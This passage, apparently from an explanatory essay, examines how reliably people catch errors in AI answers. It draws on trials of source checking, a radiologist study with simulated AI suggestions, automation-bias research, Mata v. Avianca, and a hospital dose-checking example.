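The calculation also assumes that she chooses which answers to check at random. If she were better at spotting suspicious answers, so that her 20 checks included half the wrong ones, only 6.25 errors would remain in the first case, a big improvement for the same effort. But Yazan and colleagues found no measurable difference in how often people checked right and wrong chatbot answers, so random checking may be closer to what people do.

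Catching three errors in four may be too optimistic as well. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source after a wrong answer were right 37.0 percent of the time and those who didn't 24.2 percent. If opening the source caused the whole difference, it corrected about

(37.0 − 24.2) / (100 − 24.2) ≈ 0.17

or one in six of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. At that rate, checking a fifth of the answers would leave about 9.7 of the ten errors. The questions were hard, though, and participants couldn't search beyond the three links, so a determined reader at home might do better.

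The reader would have to look for independent reports to catch the four errors that come from false pages. That works when other pages contradict the claim. But she will find nothing if nobody else has written about it, as with Germain's hot dogs, and if other sites have copied it, she may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

Time also limits how much people can check. In Kim's trial, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had sources but opened none. *Success* says that confirming a name or a statistic takes less than a minute. But a typical AI overview makes about 13 separate factual claims, so a reader who spent a minute on each would need 13 minutes to check a page that was meant to save her from reading several others.

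### Where a person does catch errors

Expertise helps because an expert can notice a false claim without opening the sources, as the search consultant Lily Ray did with the invented "Perspective" update.

The clearest evidence of how well people filter AI suggestions comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

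The experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The drop may exaggerate the harm, since correct suggestions probably raised the scores it was measured from. The suggestions were also simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

Other studies of clinicians give lower figures. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that users of one diagnostic system dropped a correct decision for its wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. *Black Box Warning* reports a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The 6 percent figure is probably lower partly because it covers only cases in which the clinician had already reached the right decision and so had something to compare the advice with.

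Experts can also miss errors completely when they don't check for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recall, lawyers with the training to look up cases submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items, trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

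High stakes make checking more worthwhile, as the inequality above shows, but they don't guarantee that anyone checks. The clinicians who accepted wrong heart readings were deciding on real treatment, and some patients received drugs they didn't need. Personal responsibility may prompt more checking than high stakes do. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes flight simulations in which people showed less of the bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulation, participants did better after the researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify what the system showed. Two-person review isn't an easy substitute, because crews in that study were as prone to the bias as individuals.

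An employer can require a named person to sign off an answer before anyone acts on it, whereas nobody can hold a private person responsible for her own search in quite the same way. The person signing off also needs enough time to check the answer, or the organisation will have someone to blame without getting better answers.

The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. This may be why explanations did so badly in Kim's trial. Apart from the few that contradicted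 themselves, they gave readers more statements to believe and no quick way to test them.

Some AI answers can be checked quickly. A programmer can run a suggested line of code, and a traveller can look up a train on the operator's timetable. A link that opened the cited page at the exact sentence would make it almost as easy to spot when an AI has misreported a source. The link wouldn't help if the page itself were false, because the reader would then need a better source and have to know which one to use.

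For a drug dose, a hospital can supply that source in advance. If the ward keeps an approved list of doses within reach, a nurse only has to look up the dose every time, including on the many days when the AI is right. She could then catch the altered olanzapine dose that GPT-4o repeated without having to notice that it looks wrong or judge the website it came from.
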